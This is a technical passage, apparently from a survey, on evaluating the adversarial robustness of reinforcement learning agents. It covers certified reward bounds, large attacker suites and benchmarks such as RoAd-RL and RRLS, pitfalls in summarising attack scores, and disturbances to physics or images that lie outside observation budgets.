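That explanation is doubtful for Euclidean budgets. In a one-step game where the reward falls steadily as one noisy number rises, and the attacker pushes that number up, the expected reward under attack equals the policy-smoothing integral exactly, whatever the distribution of clean rewards. Any valid method that uses only those rewards must give a bound that holds in this game, so with unlimited episodes it cannot prove a higher bound than the integral. The reported gain may come from how the two implementations handle sampling error or the spacing of thresholds.

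### A certificate for risk-averse reward

An expected reward can conceal rare failures. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to a measure that penalises them:

U = (1/β) · log E[ exp(βR) ], with β < 0

R is the discounted episode reward. For β close to zero, U is roughly the average of R plus β/2 times the variance of R. An agent that always earns 100 has U = 100. With β = −0.01, an agent that earns 0 or 200 with equal probability also averages 100 but has U = 57.

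The certificate comes from the same optimisation problem with −exp(βR) in place of the reward, and a final step converts the result back to U. It also has 99% confidence and one budget for the episode. The problem is stated for every ℓₚ norm with finite p, including the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and the sum of absolute changes (p = 1). For p = 1, the paper bounds the divergence by 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, where ε is now the budget for the episode. The corresponding formula in *ReCePS* must contain a misprint, since it is not zero when the budget is zero.

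Li, Panda and Xiang assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. This assumption is harmless for p up to 2, because the proof by Kumar and colleagues covers attackers who spread their budget over the episode. For larger p, spreading the budget allows a perturbation with a greater total Euclidean length. With p = 4 and an equal change at each of 625 steps, the total length is five times what the same budget allows in a single change. A certificate based only on the first step could then be too high.

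The experiments include CartPole and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained on average reward, particularly at large budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again because the agents became overcautious. In Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets ran up to 1. By the formula above, a budget of 0.3 allows a divergence of 0.997 out of a possible 1, so bounds at larger budgets can guarantee little more than the minimum possible reward.

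### Comparing certificates with different budgets

| Certificate | What it bounds | Budget | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP, action radius | Change needed to alter one action | Euclidean, per step | 95% per state |
| CROP, search | Lowest reward from one starting state | Euclidean, per step | 0.95 to the power N |
| CROP, global | Expected reward or a percentile | Euclidean, per step | 95% |
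| Policy smoothing | Expected reward | Euclidean, per episode | 95% |
| ReCePS | Expected reward | Euclidean or ℓ₁, per episode | 99% |
| Risk-sensitive certificate | Exponential utility U | ℓₚ, per episode | 99% |

The same number can describe very different attackers, depending on whether it limits each step or the whole episode. A budget of 1 per step over 500 steps allows a total Euclidean length of √500, or about 22. A certificate for an episode budget of 1 therefore covers a per-step budget of about 1/22, or 0.045. A per-step certificate at 1 does cover an episode budget of 1, because even an attacker who uses the whole budget on one step stays within the per-step limit.

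GWC and most attacks instead limit how much any one pixel can change. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by one grey level is a Euclidean change of 84/255, or 0.33. Over 250 frames of Freeway, the total Euclidean change is 5.2. To keep B/σ at 3, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.7, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

In Freeway, Wu and colleagues found that SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN agents that averaged over 10,000 noisy copies of each observation kept their clean reward even at a noise level of σ = 4. An ordinary DQN agent lost its reward at much lower noise levels.

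All these certificates apply to the agent with the noise included. If the operator removes the noise at deployment to improve play, the guarantees no longer hold, because the original network may react sharply to a perturbation that the noise would have masked. A low certificate also doesn't show that the original network is fragile, since the network may just play badly with noise. To bracket the smoothed agent's worst-case reward, a tester also has to attack the smoothed agent.

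### When a bound is too low to be useful

A certified lower bound equal to the lowest possible score is uninformative. A slightly higher bound may still be of little use if an undefended agent scores above it under the strongest known attack. Kumar and colleagues use this comparison.

The useful range can be small. In Pong, Wu and colleagues recommend noise between 0.01 and 0.03 for nearly all the agents they tested. At σ = 0.03, the percentile bound for 500 steps stops working at a per-step budget of about 0.0046, which is enough to change a single pixel by about one grey level. Changing every pixel in the frame by that much would take roughly 70 times the budget. Interval bounds handle this larger budget in Pong for SA-DQN, which needs no added noise.

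## Testing against many attacks and reporting the result

When certified bounds are too loose to be useful, a tester can still approach the worst-case reward from above by running many attacks and reporting the lowest result:

R_wc ≤ min( E₁, E₂, …, E_K ), where E_k is the expected reward under attacker k

More attackers can only tighten this bound, but a thousand with the same flaw may get no closer to R_wc than one.

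### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard tool for this kind of test on image classifiers. It runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and a random search that needs no gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. The settings are the same for every classifier, so two laboratories testing the same network should get nearly the same result.

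RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started later that year, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It accepts only some kinds of defence, because fixed attacks can fail against networks that act randomly or have misleading gradients. *RoAd-RL* credits RobustBench and similar tools with making results much easier to reproduce, and argues that reinforcement learning has no equivalent in wide use.

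AutoAttack can use fixed settings because it attacks each image from scratch with a short search. The strongest attacks on agents, such as SA-RL and PA-AD, require training an attacker against the particular agent, and the best training settings vary.

Andam and colleagues measured how much the most damaging attack settings vary between agents. They trained agents with six robust training methods and attacked each with PA-AD, using the same 432 combinations of settings. For each agent, they listed the most damaging 5% of combinations, about 22. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, if two lists of 22 share four combinations, their similarity is 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so a suite tuned on one kind of agent would consist mostly of weaker attackers against another. A standard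 for agents can fix the range of settings to try, but the tester still has to retrain the attackers for every agent.

AutoAttack also chooses the most damaging attack separately for each picture. A tester could likewise take the lowest reward for each starting state, but only if the agent and the environment are deterministic. Otherwise, the lowest reward may come from bad luck in one episode.

### 2,328 attackers for each agent

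In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published a test of this kind on three simulated robots. They trained every attacker with three random seeds for each combination of settings.

| Attack | Combinations of settings | Attackers | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

Each attack ran for 1,000 episodes. The last column shows the computation needed to test one training method on one robot. Training the attackers alone takes about 4.2 billion environment steps, roughly 2,000 times the 2 million steps used to train the agent. For eight training methods and three robots, the total was about 33,000 CPU-hours, or three weeks on a machine with 64 processor cores. That doesn't include training the agents or the preliminary tests used to choose them.

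The table shows some of the results. "SA" is the training penalty used in SA-PPO. The RaC methods ("robustness as a constraint") adjust the weight of the robustness penalty during training. The score for each attack is the lowest that any of its attackers achieved.

| Robot | Training method | Clean | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
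| HalfCheetah | SA | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4,818 | 4,831 |
| Hopper | WocaR-RL | 3,317 | 596 | 761 | 727 |
| Hopper | SA | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,526 | 1,487 | 1,525 |
| Walker2d | WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| Walker2d | SA | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |
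| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |

A RaC agent has the highest minimum score on every robot. WocaR-RL loses nearly all its reward on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and SA's reward falls from 6,129 to 401 on Walker2d.

Robust Sarsa gave the lowest score for 13 of the 24 agents in the study, SA-RL for 8 and PA-AD for 3. This is surprising, because Robust Sarsa doesn't plan ahead and PA-AD had three times as many attackers. Many of the margins are too small to matter, but a well-tuned one-step attack clearly belongs in the test suite.

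Dropping PA-AD would have saved two thirds of the computing time and changed the lowest score of only three agents. But one of them was the RaC-Mono agent on Walker2d, whose lowest score would have been 2,667 instead of 1,603. The tester could not have known in advance which agents' lowest scores would change.

Testing with many attackers helps when few of them succeed. Suppose only 1% of the settings in a search produce an attacker that finds an agent's weakness. A tester who tries 30 settings at random has a 74% chance of missing it. With 100 settings the chance is 37%, and with 216 it is 11%. Earlier studies tried numbers of settings in this range.

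But a tester may not need the full grid. Andam and colleagues also trained Robust Sarsa attackers with 7, 14, 28 and 56 randomly chosen settings against agents trained with PA-ATLA. As the number of settings grew, the best of these attackers came closer in strength to the best one from the full grid, but none surpassed it. They still prefer the grid because it makes the test easier to repeat. They made this comparison only with Robust Sarsa, so a small random search may not work for PA-AD or SA-RL.

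### Why the new scores differ from the published ones

The new scores for WocaR-RL seem to contradict the original results. Liang and colleagues tested their WocaR-RL agents with 30 Robust Sarsa value functions, 100 SA-RL attackers and 100 PA-AD attackers, and the agents kept most of their reward. The next table compares the original and new scores.

| Robot | Training method | Clean, 2022 | Lowest, 2022 | Clean, 2026 | Lowest, 2026 |
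|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL | 6,032 | 4,269 | 5,666 | −89 |
| Hopper | WocaR-RL | 3,616 | 2,390 | 3,317 | 596 |
| Walker2d | WocaR-RL | 4,156 | 2,722 | 6,403 | 185 |
| HalfCheetah | SA | 3,632 | 2,512 | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| Hopper | SA | 3,705 | 856 | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | SA | 4,487 | 1,042 | 6,129 | 401 |

Using more attackers cannot explain all of these differences. It can only lower an agent's lowest score, apart from sampling error, but SA's lowest score on HalfCheetah rose by 1,284 points. The agents or the quality of the attackers must have changed too.

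For the 2026 tests, Andam and colleagues trained new agents, each for 2 million steps and with a small network without memory. Liang and colleagues describe a network with memory for their WocaR-RL agents. The 2026 tests also used an updated version of the simulated robots.

The WocaR-RL training method itself differed from the original, which includes a penalty much like SA's but gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. Andam and colleagues left such penalties out of WocaR-RL and other methods to measure what each method contributes by itself. The WocaR-RL scores in their two papers are identical, so the −89 comes from an agent trained without the penalty.

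Adding the SA penalty back raises WocaR-RL's lowest score considerably, to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and 4,444 on Walker2d, both higher than the scores published in 2022. On Hopper it rises only to 1,151, less than half the published 2,390. The collapse on HalfCheetah is therefore weak evidence about the full method, but it does suggest that training an agent on worst-case value estimates alone is not enough. Liang and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion on Hopper, where their agent still outperformed the ATLA agents when none of them used the penalty.

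A method's released code can also differ from its published description. Andam and colleagues found that the code for WocaR-RL leaves out the state weights described in its paper, and that the code for RADIAL uses a different training loss from the published one. A tester who implements the method from the paper may therefore train a different agent from one who runs the released code.

None of this explains why SA fell on Walker2d, because SA consists only of the penalty. The new agent's clean reward is 1,642 points higher than the old one's, so it may have learned a faster but less stable way of walking. The larger search may also have found an attack that the older one missed. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the 2,328-attacker search against the original agents.

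### RoAd-RL: a standard set of simpler attacks

*RoAd-RL*, published in June 2026, takes an approach closer to RobustBench. It runs the same attacks on six agents in two environments, Lunar Lander and Highway. Highway is a driving task in which the agent observes 25 numbers. Each agent was trained with DQN, PPO or SAC (soft actor-critic), which is usually used for continuous actions.

The benchmark's stated total is 192 configurations: six agents, four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence settings. But the results cover only seven defence settings, including no defence. Each configuration runs for 600 episodes, spread over five budgets from 0 to 0.05.

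The three attacks are FGSM, PGD and JSMA. JSMA changes only the two most influential numbers in the observation at each iteration. All three are designed to change the agent's output immediately, and none involves training an attacker or planning ahead, so they are a weak set by the standards of the robot tests above.

For each attack, RoAd-RL draws a curve of the agent's reward against the budget and measures the area under it:

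score = area under the curve with the attack ÷ area under the curve without it

A score of 1 means that the attack had no effect on average. These are the scores without a defence:

| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
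| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

For the DQN agent in Lunar Lander, one-step FGSM did more damage than ten-step PGD. *RoAd-RL* suggests that a single gradient step is enough to change the agent's decision, but that doesn't explain why ten steps would do less. The step size is a possible cause. FGSM always moves a reading to the limit of the budget, but each PGD step is only a tenth of the budget, so PGD reaches the limit only if all ten steps push the reading the same way. Larger steps would let PGD reach the limit and still have steps left to change direction.

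PGD may also have found a larger change in the agent's output that reduced the reward less. The results have no standard errors, so chance is a third possibility. In any case, a tester who sees a one-step search beat a longer one should check the longer one before reporting either score.

The PPO agent in Lunar Lander seems to benefit from every attack. *RoAd-RL* warns against reading this as robustness, because the agent plays badly even without an attack. The score is also the reward under attack divided by the clean reward, so a small clean reward exaggerates any change. If an agent normally earns 40 points, an accidental gain of 20 gives it a score of 1.5. The same gain would give an agent that normally earns 270 points a score of only 1.07.

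The PPO agent in Highway scores exactly 1.000 under all three attacks, with every defence. An agent that always takes the same action would produce this result, because the benchmark reuses the same random seeds and the agent's observations would make no difference. RoAd-RL doesn't report the agent's actions, so we can only infer that PPO behaves this way, but the effect of one defence supports the inference. That defence replaces suspicious observations with older ones, which reduces the SAC agent's score in Highway to between 0.15 and 0.17 but doesn't change PPO's. A tester could check the inference by counting how many different actions the PPO agent takes. If it takes only one, errors in its observations can't change what it does, but it is also useless for any task that requires responding to the road.

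The scores for SAC and DQN are also hard to compare. The budget limits the change to each number for agents with discrete actions, such as DQN, but limits the Euclidean length of the whole change for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC. With 25 numbers, a limit of ε on each one allows a Euclidean length of up to 5ε, so the attacks on SAC in Highway were limited to much smaller changes.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

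RoAd-RL's defences process each observation after the attack has perturbed it and before the agent sees it. According to the published interface, the attack receives the observation, the agent's policy and the budget, but not the defence. It therefore computes its perturbation for the undefended agent and is not adaptive.

Temporal smoothing, a defence that gives the agent the average of the last three observations, raises the SAC agent's score in Lunar Lander under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. If an attacker shifts one reading by +ε, −ε and +ε over three steps, the average shifts by only ε/3. But if the attacker uses +ε every time, the average shifts by the full ε, as if there were no defence. An attacker who doesn't know about the smoothing has no reason to keep the shifts consistent, so the improvement might disappear against an attacker who does know.

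The agent to test here is the network plus the smoothing, which gives it a short memory. A fair attack would therefore compute its gradients through the smoothing average and plan over several steps. Until someone runs such an attack, the 0.752 result shows only that smoothing helps against this version of PGD.

The benchmark's low scores are more dependable. In Highway, the SAC agent scores about 1.00 under attack without a defence, but smoothing lowers this to between 0.53 and 0.55. A defence that lowers the score this much under a weak attack cannot be safe under a strong one. *RoAd-RL* rightly recommends checking how a defence affects performance both with and without an attack.

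Standard attacks make results repeatable but not attack-agnostic. Changing PGD's step size could change an agent's score without any change to the agent, while the agent's greedy worst-case reward would stay the same. Once a fixed set of attacks becomes the target, developers can also adjust their defences until those particular attacks fail.

### How averages hide a failure

After running many attacks, a tester has to summarise the scores. Suppose that five attacks give the following results for two agents:

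| Agent | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 2,400 | 0 |
| B | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The mean ranks A first, although attack 5 reduces A's score to 0. An attacker would use that attack. The mean also depends on how many weak attacks the tester includes. Fifteen more attacks like the first four would raise A's mean to 2,850, while its lowest score would stay at 0.

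Andam and colleagues found this pattern when they compared five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers. One agent avoided catastrophic results under all of them, but another ranked first by both mean and median reward, even though some attackers reduced its reward almost to zero.

They recommend either the lowest score or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the scores under the strongest attackers:

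CVaR_α = the mean score over the strongest fraction α of the attackers

With α = 0.01 and 2,328 attackers, CVaR averages the 23 lowest scores. It depends less on a single result than the minimum does, and a tester can choose α according to how much rare failures matter. The choice of α can change how methods rank. On Walker2d, SA did worse than the paper's own method, Advis, for α up to about 0.02 and better for larger values. This suggests that few attackers found SA's weakness, so a small search could easily have missed it.

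However, α is a share of the settings that the tester happened to try, not the probability that a real attacker will succeed. Suppose 20 of 400 attackers reduce an agent's reward to 0 and the rest leave it at 3,000. With α = 0.05, the CVaR is 0. If the tester adds 1,600 harmless attackers, the strongest 5% now includes 80 harmless ones, and the CVaR rises to 2,400 even though the agent is as vulnerable as before.

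### How the area under the curve hides a failure

RoAd-RL's score averages over budgets instead of attackers. Suppose an agent keeps all its reward up to a budget of 0.025 and loses all of it at 0.05. With straight lines between the measured points, its score is 0.75. A second agent, whose reward falls steadily by half as the budget rises from 0 to 0.05, also scores 0.75. A user who expects errors of up to 0.05 would much prefer the second agent.

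The curve itself is more informative than the area under it. Andam and colleagues attacked agents on Hopper with Robust Sarsa at three budgets. As ε rose from 0.05 to 0.075 and then 0.1, Advis fell from 2,006 to 1,613 and then 1,116, while SA went from 1,366 to 1,363 and then 1,079. Advis's lead therefore shrank from 640 at the smallest budget to 37 at the largest.

A curve of reward against the perturbation budget ε also provides a check on the attacks. An attacker with a larger budget can still use any smaller perturbation, so an agent's worst-case reward cannot rise as ε increases. If the measured reward rises by more than sampling error, the search at the larger budget missed a stronger attack. The tester can then reuse the attack found at the smaller budget.

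### The average over episodes

Each attacker's score summarizes many episodes. R_wc is a minimum over expected rewards, so the ordinary mean is the summary that matches this definition. Andam and colleagues instead report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes and averages the rest. This makes the score less sensitive to a few unusual episodes.

The interquartile mean can also hide a common failure. If a robot falls immediately in 20% of episodes and earns 5,000 in the others, its mean is 4,000 but its interquartile mean is 5,000. The interquartile mean can also be much lower than the mean. SA's score of 401 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 2,097, so some episodes must have scored much higher than 401. If the agent earned about 400 in 80% of episodes and 5,600 in the rest, the mean would be about 1,440, but the interquartile mean would be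 about 400 and the standard deviation about 2,080, close to the published figures.

The actual rewards may be distributed differently, but the example shows that an interquartile mean is not a reliable upper bound on R_wc, because it can be lower than the expected reward under the same attack, and so lower than R_wc. The advrl library, which Andam and colleagues released for these tests, also saves the ordinary mean, so reporting both would take no extra computing.

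### The lowest of many noisy scores

Choosing the lowest score introduces a different error. Suppose the agent's expected reward is 1,000 under each of 2,328 attackers, with a standard deviation of 1,000 between episodes. If the tester runs 50 episodes per attacker, each average has a standard error of about 141. Some averages will be above 1,000 and others below, but the tester reports the lowest.

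With this many independent averages, the lowest is typically about 3.5 standard errors below the true value, so the tester would report around 510 instead of 1,000. With only 30 attackers, the tester would typically report about 710. Trying more attackers makes the agent look worse even when the added ones are no stronger than the rest.

This bias works in the opposite direction to the error from a poor search. The two may partly cancel, but a tester cannot tell by how much.

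Running more episodes per attacker reduces the bias. With 1,000 episodes each, as in the September 2026 study, the lowest score in the example would be about 890. WocaR-RL's drop on HalfCheetah is far too large to result from selecting the lowest score, since its score under SA-RL has a standard deviation of only 162. For SA on Walker2d, selection could lower the score by roughly 230 points if many attackers were about equally strong.

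The remedy is simple:

1. Test all the attackers and pick the one with the lowest average reward.
2. Run that attacker again on fresh episodes with new random seeds.
3. Report the average of the fresh episodes only.

The tester did not use the new episodes to choose the attacker, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the agent's expected reward under that attacker. In the example, it would be close to 1,000. The expected reward is an upper bound on R_wc even if the tester picked the wrong attacker, and the estimate has only the usual sampling error. In a test of 2,328 attackers with 1,000 episodes each, another 1,000 episodes would increase the total by less than 0.05%. Neither of the two papers by Andam and colleagues describes such a re-test.

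A tester can also use this method to save time by giving every attacker a short test, then running longer tests on the most promising ones. The final score should still come from episodes that were not used to choose the attackers.

### Which trained agent to report

Training the same method twice can produce agents that differ greatly in robustness, so the choice of agent affects the result as much as the choice of attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and robot, attacked all of them, and reported the one with median robustness. Liang and colleagues likewise chose from 30 agents one with middling performance.

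Andam and colleagues instead reported the scores of the agent that did best under attack. To find it, they chose agents with good clean rewards, removed those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, and ran the full test on the rest. This makes the low scores for WocaR-RL more striking, since no other WocaR-RL agent that reached the full test did better.

Picking the best agent favours methods with more candidates. The search for the RaC methods covered at least twice as many combinations of settings as the search for SA, so RaC had more chances to produce an unusually robust agent, which could explain part of its lead. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of candidates, choose an agent using one set of attackers, and report its lowest reward under a different set.

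Someone who plans to deploy a particular agent, such as the best one, needs that agent's score. For someone choosing a training method, the median score is a reasonable guide to what the method usually produces. But the median can hide unreliable training, because 10 of the 21 agents could fail completely without affecting it.

The order of the calculations matters as well. Suppose a method produces three agents, each with a different weakness:

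| Agent | Attack X | Attack Y | Attack Z | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

If the tester takes the median over agents for each attack and then reports the lowest median, the method scores 3,000, even though at least one attack reduces each agent's reward to 0. To avoid this, the tester should average each agent's reward over episodes for each attack, take the lowest average for each agent, and then report the median of these over agents.

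## Disturbances that an observation budget leaves out

The final score covers only the disturbances that the observation budget allows, however carefully a tester combines attacks, agents and episodes. In Pong, certified output bounds show that a change of one grey level can almost never alter the SA-DQN agent's actions, so its score of 21 is safe from nearly any such attack. The bounds don't cover a one-pixel camera shift, a faster ball or an opponent with an unfamiliar style of play.

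A threat model specifies what can go wrong and by how much. Greedy worst-case reward and certified lower bounds depend on the threat model, though not on the choice of attack. An agent with a perfect score for small observation changes may still fail under a different kind of disturbance.

### When the physics changes

In the SA-MDP, the agent receives false observations of an unchanged world. A robust Markov decision process does the reverse: the agent's observations are correct, but the world may behave differently from the one it trained in. The tester chooses an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible transition models, for example one for each weight that a robot's torso might have. The agent's worst-case value in state s is:

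V_𝒫(s) = min over p in 𝒫 of V_p(s)

V_p(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if the model p governs the environment.

The minimum total reward depends on whether the physics can change during an episode. Suppose a robot takes two steps on a floor with unknown friction. Low friction gives rewards of 1 and then 5, and high friction gives 5 and then 2. If the friction stays the same, the worst total is 6. If an adversary can switch from low to high after the first step, the worst total is 3. Researchers call the first case the static model and the second the dynamic model.

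Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, explain that the two worst cases coincide when the agent's policy does not change over time and the uncertainty set is "rectangular", meaning it allows a separate choice of physics for every state and action. Real physical parameters rarely vary like this. A robot's torso weighs the same wherever the robot stands, so the dynamic model can be far too pessimistic.

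### Testing on a grid of physical parameters

For the static model, a tester can simply try many settings of the simulator. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, turned this into a standard test with six MuJoCo tasks and up to three varying parameters per task. For Hopper, these are the friction of the floor and the masses of the torso and thigh. The test has three steps:

1. Divide each parameter's range evenly and list every combination of values.
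2. Run the agent for several episodes at each combination, with its weights fixed.
3. Average the rewards at each combination. The lowest average is the worst-case score, and the mean over all combinations is the average-case score.

With ten values per parameter, three parameters require 1,000 versions of the robot, and ten parameters would require 10 billion. The true worst case may also lie between grid points, so the grid gives only an upper bound:

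dynamic worst case ≤ static worst case ≤ lowest expected reward on the grid

The score also depends on the ranges chosen. In RRLS, Hopper's torso mass varies from 0.1 to 3.0, but its normal value is 3.53. Since the grid excludes the normal value, the lowest reward on the grid could in principle be higher than the clean reward.

Zouitine and colleagues compared five training methods on five of the robots. TD3 is a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Domain randomisation trains the agent on randomly drawn physical parameters, while M2TD3 trains it against an adversary that picks harmful parameters. RARL and NR-MDP also use an adversary. In RARL's original form it pushes on the robot's body, and in NR-MDP it interferes with the agent's actions. On the scale below, TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

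| Training method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 performed best in the worst case, and domain randomisation performed best on average. NR-MDP, which trains agents against altered actions, did worse than ordinary TD3 in the worst case on all five robots, so this training did not protect the agents from altered physics.

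Many of the differences are uncertain. On the humanoid stand-up task, M2TD3's worst-case score of 1.0 has a standard deviation of 3.32 across ten training runs. Each run was also tested on only five episodes per grid point, so picking the lowest average biases the score downward, as it does in tests with many attackers.

### Searching for the worst physics step by step

A search that concentrates on harmful settings can avoid the cost of a full grid. IWOCS (Incremental Worst-Case Search), from the paper by Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, alternates between such a search and training:

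1. Train an agent for one set of physical parameters.
2. Find the parameters that give the current agent its lowest reward.
3. Train another agent for those parameters and add it to the collection.
4. Form a combined agent. In each state, it values every action by the lowest Q-value that any agent in the collection gives it, and takes the action with the highest result.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the search finds nothing worse than the combined agent's own values predict.

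Step 2 is an attack on the physics instead of the observations, and a tester could run it against any fixed agent. Zouitine and colleagues use an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, which tries a group of parameter settings and moves towards the most harmful ones. It needs no gradients and can handle more parameters than a grid search, but like any attack, it may miss the worst setting.

On 11 versions of the MuJoCo tasks, IWOCS had an average worst-case score of 1.88, again on a scale where TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is 1. A variant of IWOCS that used a grid in step 2 averaged 2.04. Much of the grid variant's lead over M2TD3 comes from two Hopper tasks, where it scored 6.52 and 4.94. Without them, its average is 1.22. Both IWOCS and the grid variant did worse than M2TD3 on the four-legged Ant.

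The search can also stop too early. On one humanoid task, four of ten runs stopped after a single round, with a worst-case reward of 56,700. The other six reached between 68,800 and 74,600.

### Benchmarks with many kinds of disturbance

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, ICLR 2025) is a benchmark with more than 60 tasks, including robot control, tasks with safety limits and tasks for several cooperating agents. A tester can disturb the agent's observations, rewards and actions as well as its environment. The disturbance can be random or adversarial, and it can change the robot's own body or come from outside, like wind. It can act at every step or only occasionally, during training or only afterwards.

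The benchmark's usual score is the agent's reward in the environment where it is deployed, not its worst-case reward. For example, Gu and colleagues added random noise to the observations of a PPO agent on HalfCheetah. Its reward fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the agent had trained without noise.

In one adversarial test, a large language model received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and produced a false observation. The attack lowered a PPO agent's reward on Ant more than random noise in the same range did. Random noise is a weak comparison, so the result does not show how close the attack came to the worst case. Schott and colleagues describe RRLS and Robust Gymnasium as young libraries with limited adoption.

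RobustRLlib, from October 2026, provides more direct evidence on whether robustness carries over. Chen and colleagues trained agents with many methods, fixed their weights and tested them under 273 disturbance settings. They scored the agents on a scale where 0 and 100 correspond to two reference rewards for each task. In the main comparison, agents trained with robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than those trained with standard methods under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest.

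A version of ATLA-PPO with SA-PPO's penalty, designed for perturbed observations, also did best when the disturbance affected the agent's actions. But domain randomisation did best under changed physics and delayed actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method targets does not reliably predict which disturbance it will handle best.

Several disturbances at once lowered scores more than any one of them alone. In this test, the ATLA-PPO variant kept less than half of its undisturbed score on both tasks. On the walking task, delays alone lowered the score by about two thirds, because a late correction makes a balancing robot fall. A test that perturbs observations without adding delays would not reveal this weakness.

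### Small changes that exceed the pixel budget

An ordinary change to an image can exceed the pixel budget even when it looks minor. If a picture of a white ball on a black background shifts by one pixel, some pixels change from black to white, which is 255 times the standard budget of one grey level.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested several such changes in five Atari games, including blurring, shifts of one or two pixels, rotations of 1.4 to 5 degrees and slight changes of perspective. None of these changes used information about the agent. The table compares the rewards under three of them with the reward under an optimised attack that uses the agent's network.

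| Game | Optimised attack | Brightness and contrast | Rotation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 15 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| JamesBond | 285 | 45 | 190 | 75 |
| Pong | −20.8 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.9 |
| Riverraid | 1,168 | 744 | 873 | 486 |
| TimePilot | 4,090 | 3,180 | 3,150 | 3,550 |

The perspective change gave a lower average reward than the optimised attack in every game, although the difference in Pong was negligible. Korkmaz also measured how different the images looked, using a network whose responses roughly match human judgements of similarity. Across six kinds of simple change and five games, the changed image was closer to the original by this measure than the attacked image was in 27 of 30 cases.

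The optimised attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action, not the one that reduces reward the most, so these results do not show that simple changes are stronger than the best attacks. Learned attacks such as PA-AD would be a tougher comparison.

Korkmaz also claims, more surprisingly, that robust training can make this weakness worse. Agents trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of the simple changes. According to Li and colleagues, the affected agents were trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL, the two methods with the highest certified scores in earlier sections. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the finding as showing that certified training limits generalisation.

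The finding does not contradict the certificates, since a rotated image lies outside the ball of observations they cover. But it matters to anyone who picks an agent for its certified score. If the camera is more likely to tilt than to suffer a precisely chosen error of one grey level, the ordinary agent may be the safer choice.

### Perturbations linked over time

Most observation attacks can choose a completely new error at each step. Real errors often drift slowly instead. In 2024, Liang and colleagues proposed attacks that link each perturbation δₜ to the next one:

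‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄, in addition to the usual limit ε on each perturbation

A small ε̄ forces the error to change gradually. Li and colleagues report that the linked attack lowered the rewards of robust agents further than earlier attacks had.

Requiring perturbations to be linked only removes options from the attacker, so the worst-case reward under linked attacks can never be lower than R_wc for the same ε. If a linked attack does more damage than the standard ones, the standard ones missed a harmful perturbation they could have used. The threat model here was wide enough, but the attacks used to test it were too weak. A valid certified lower bound for attackers with memory would already cover linked attacks.

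### Opponents that never touch the observations

In a two-player game, an attacker may only need to play legal moves that lead the agent into situations it handles badly. The agent sees everything correctly, so this attack is possible even with an observation budget of zero.

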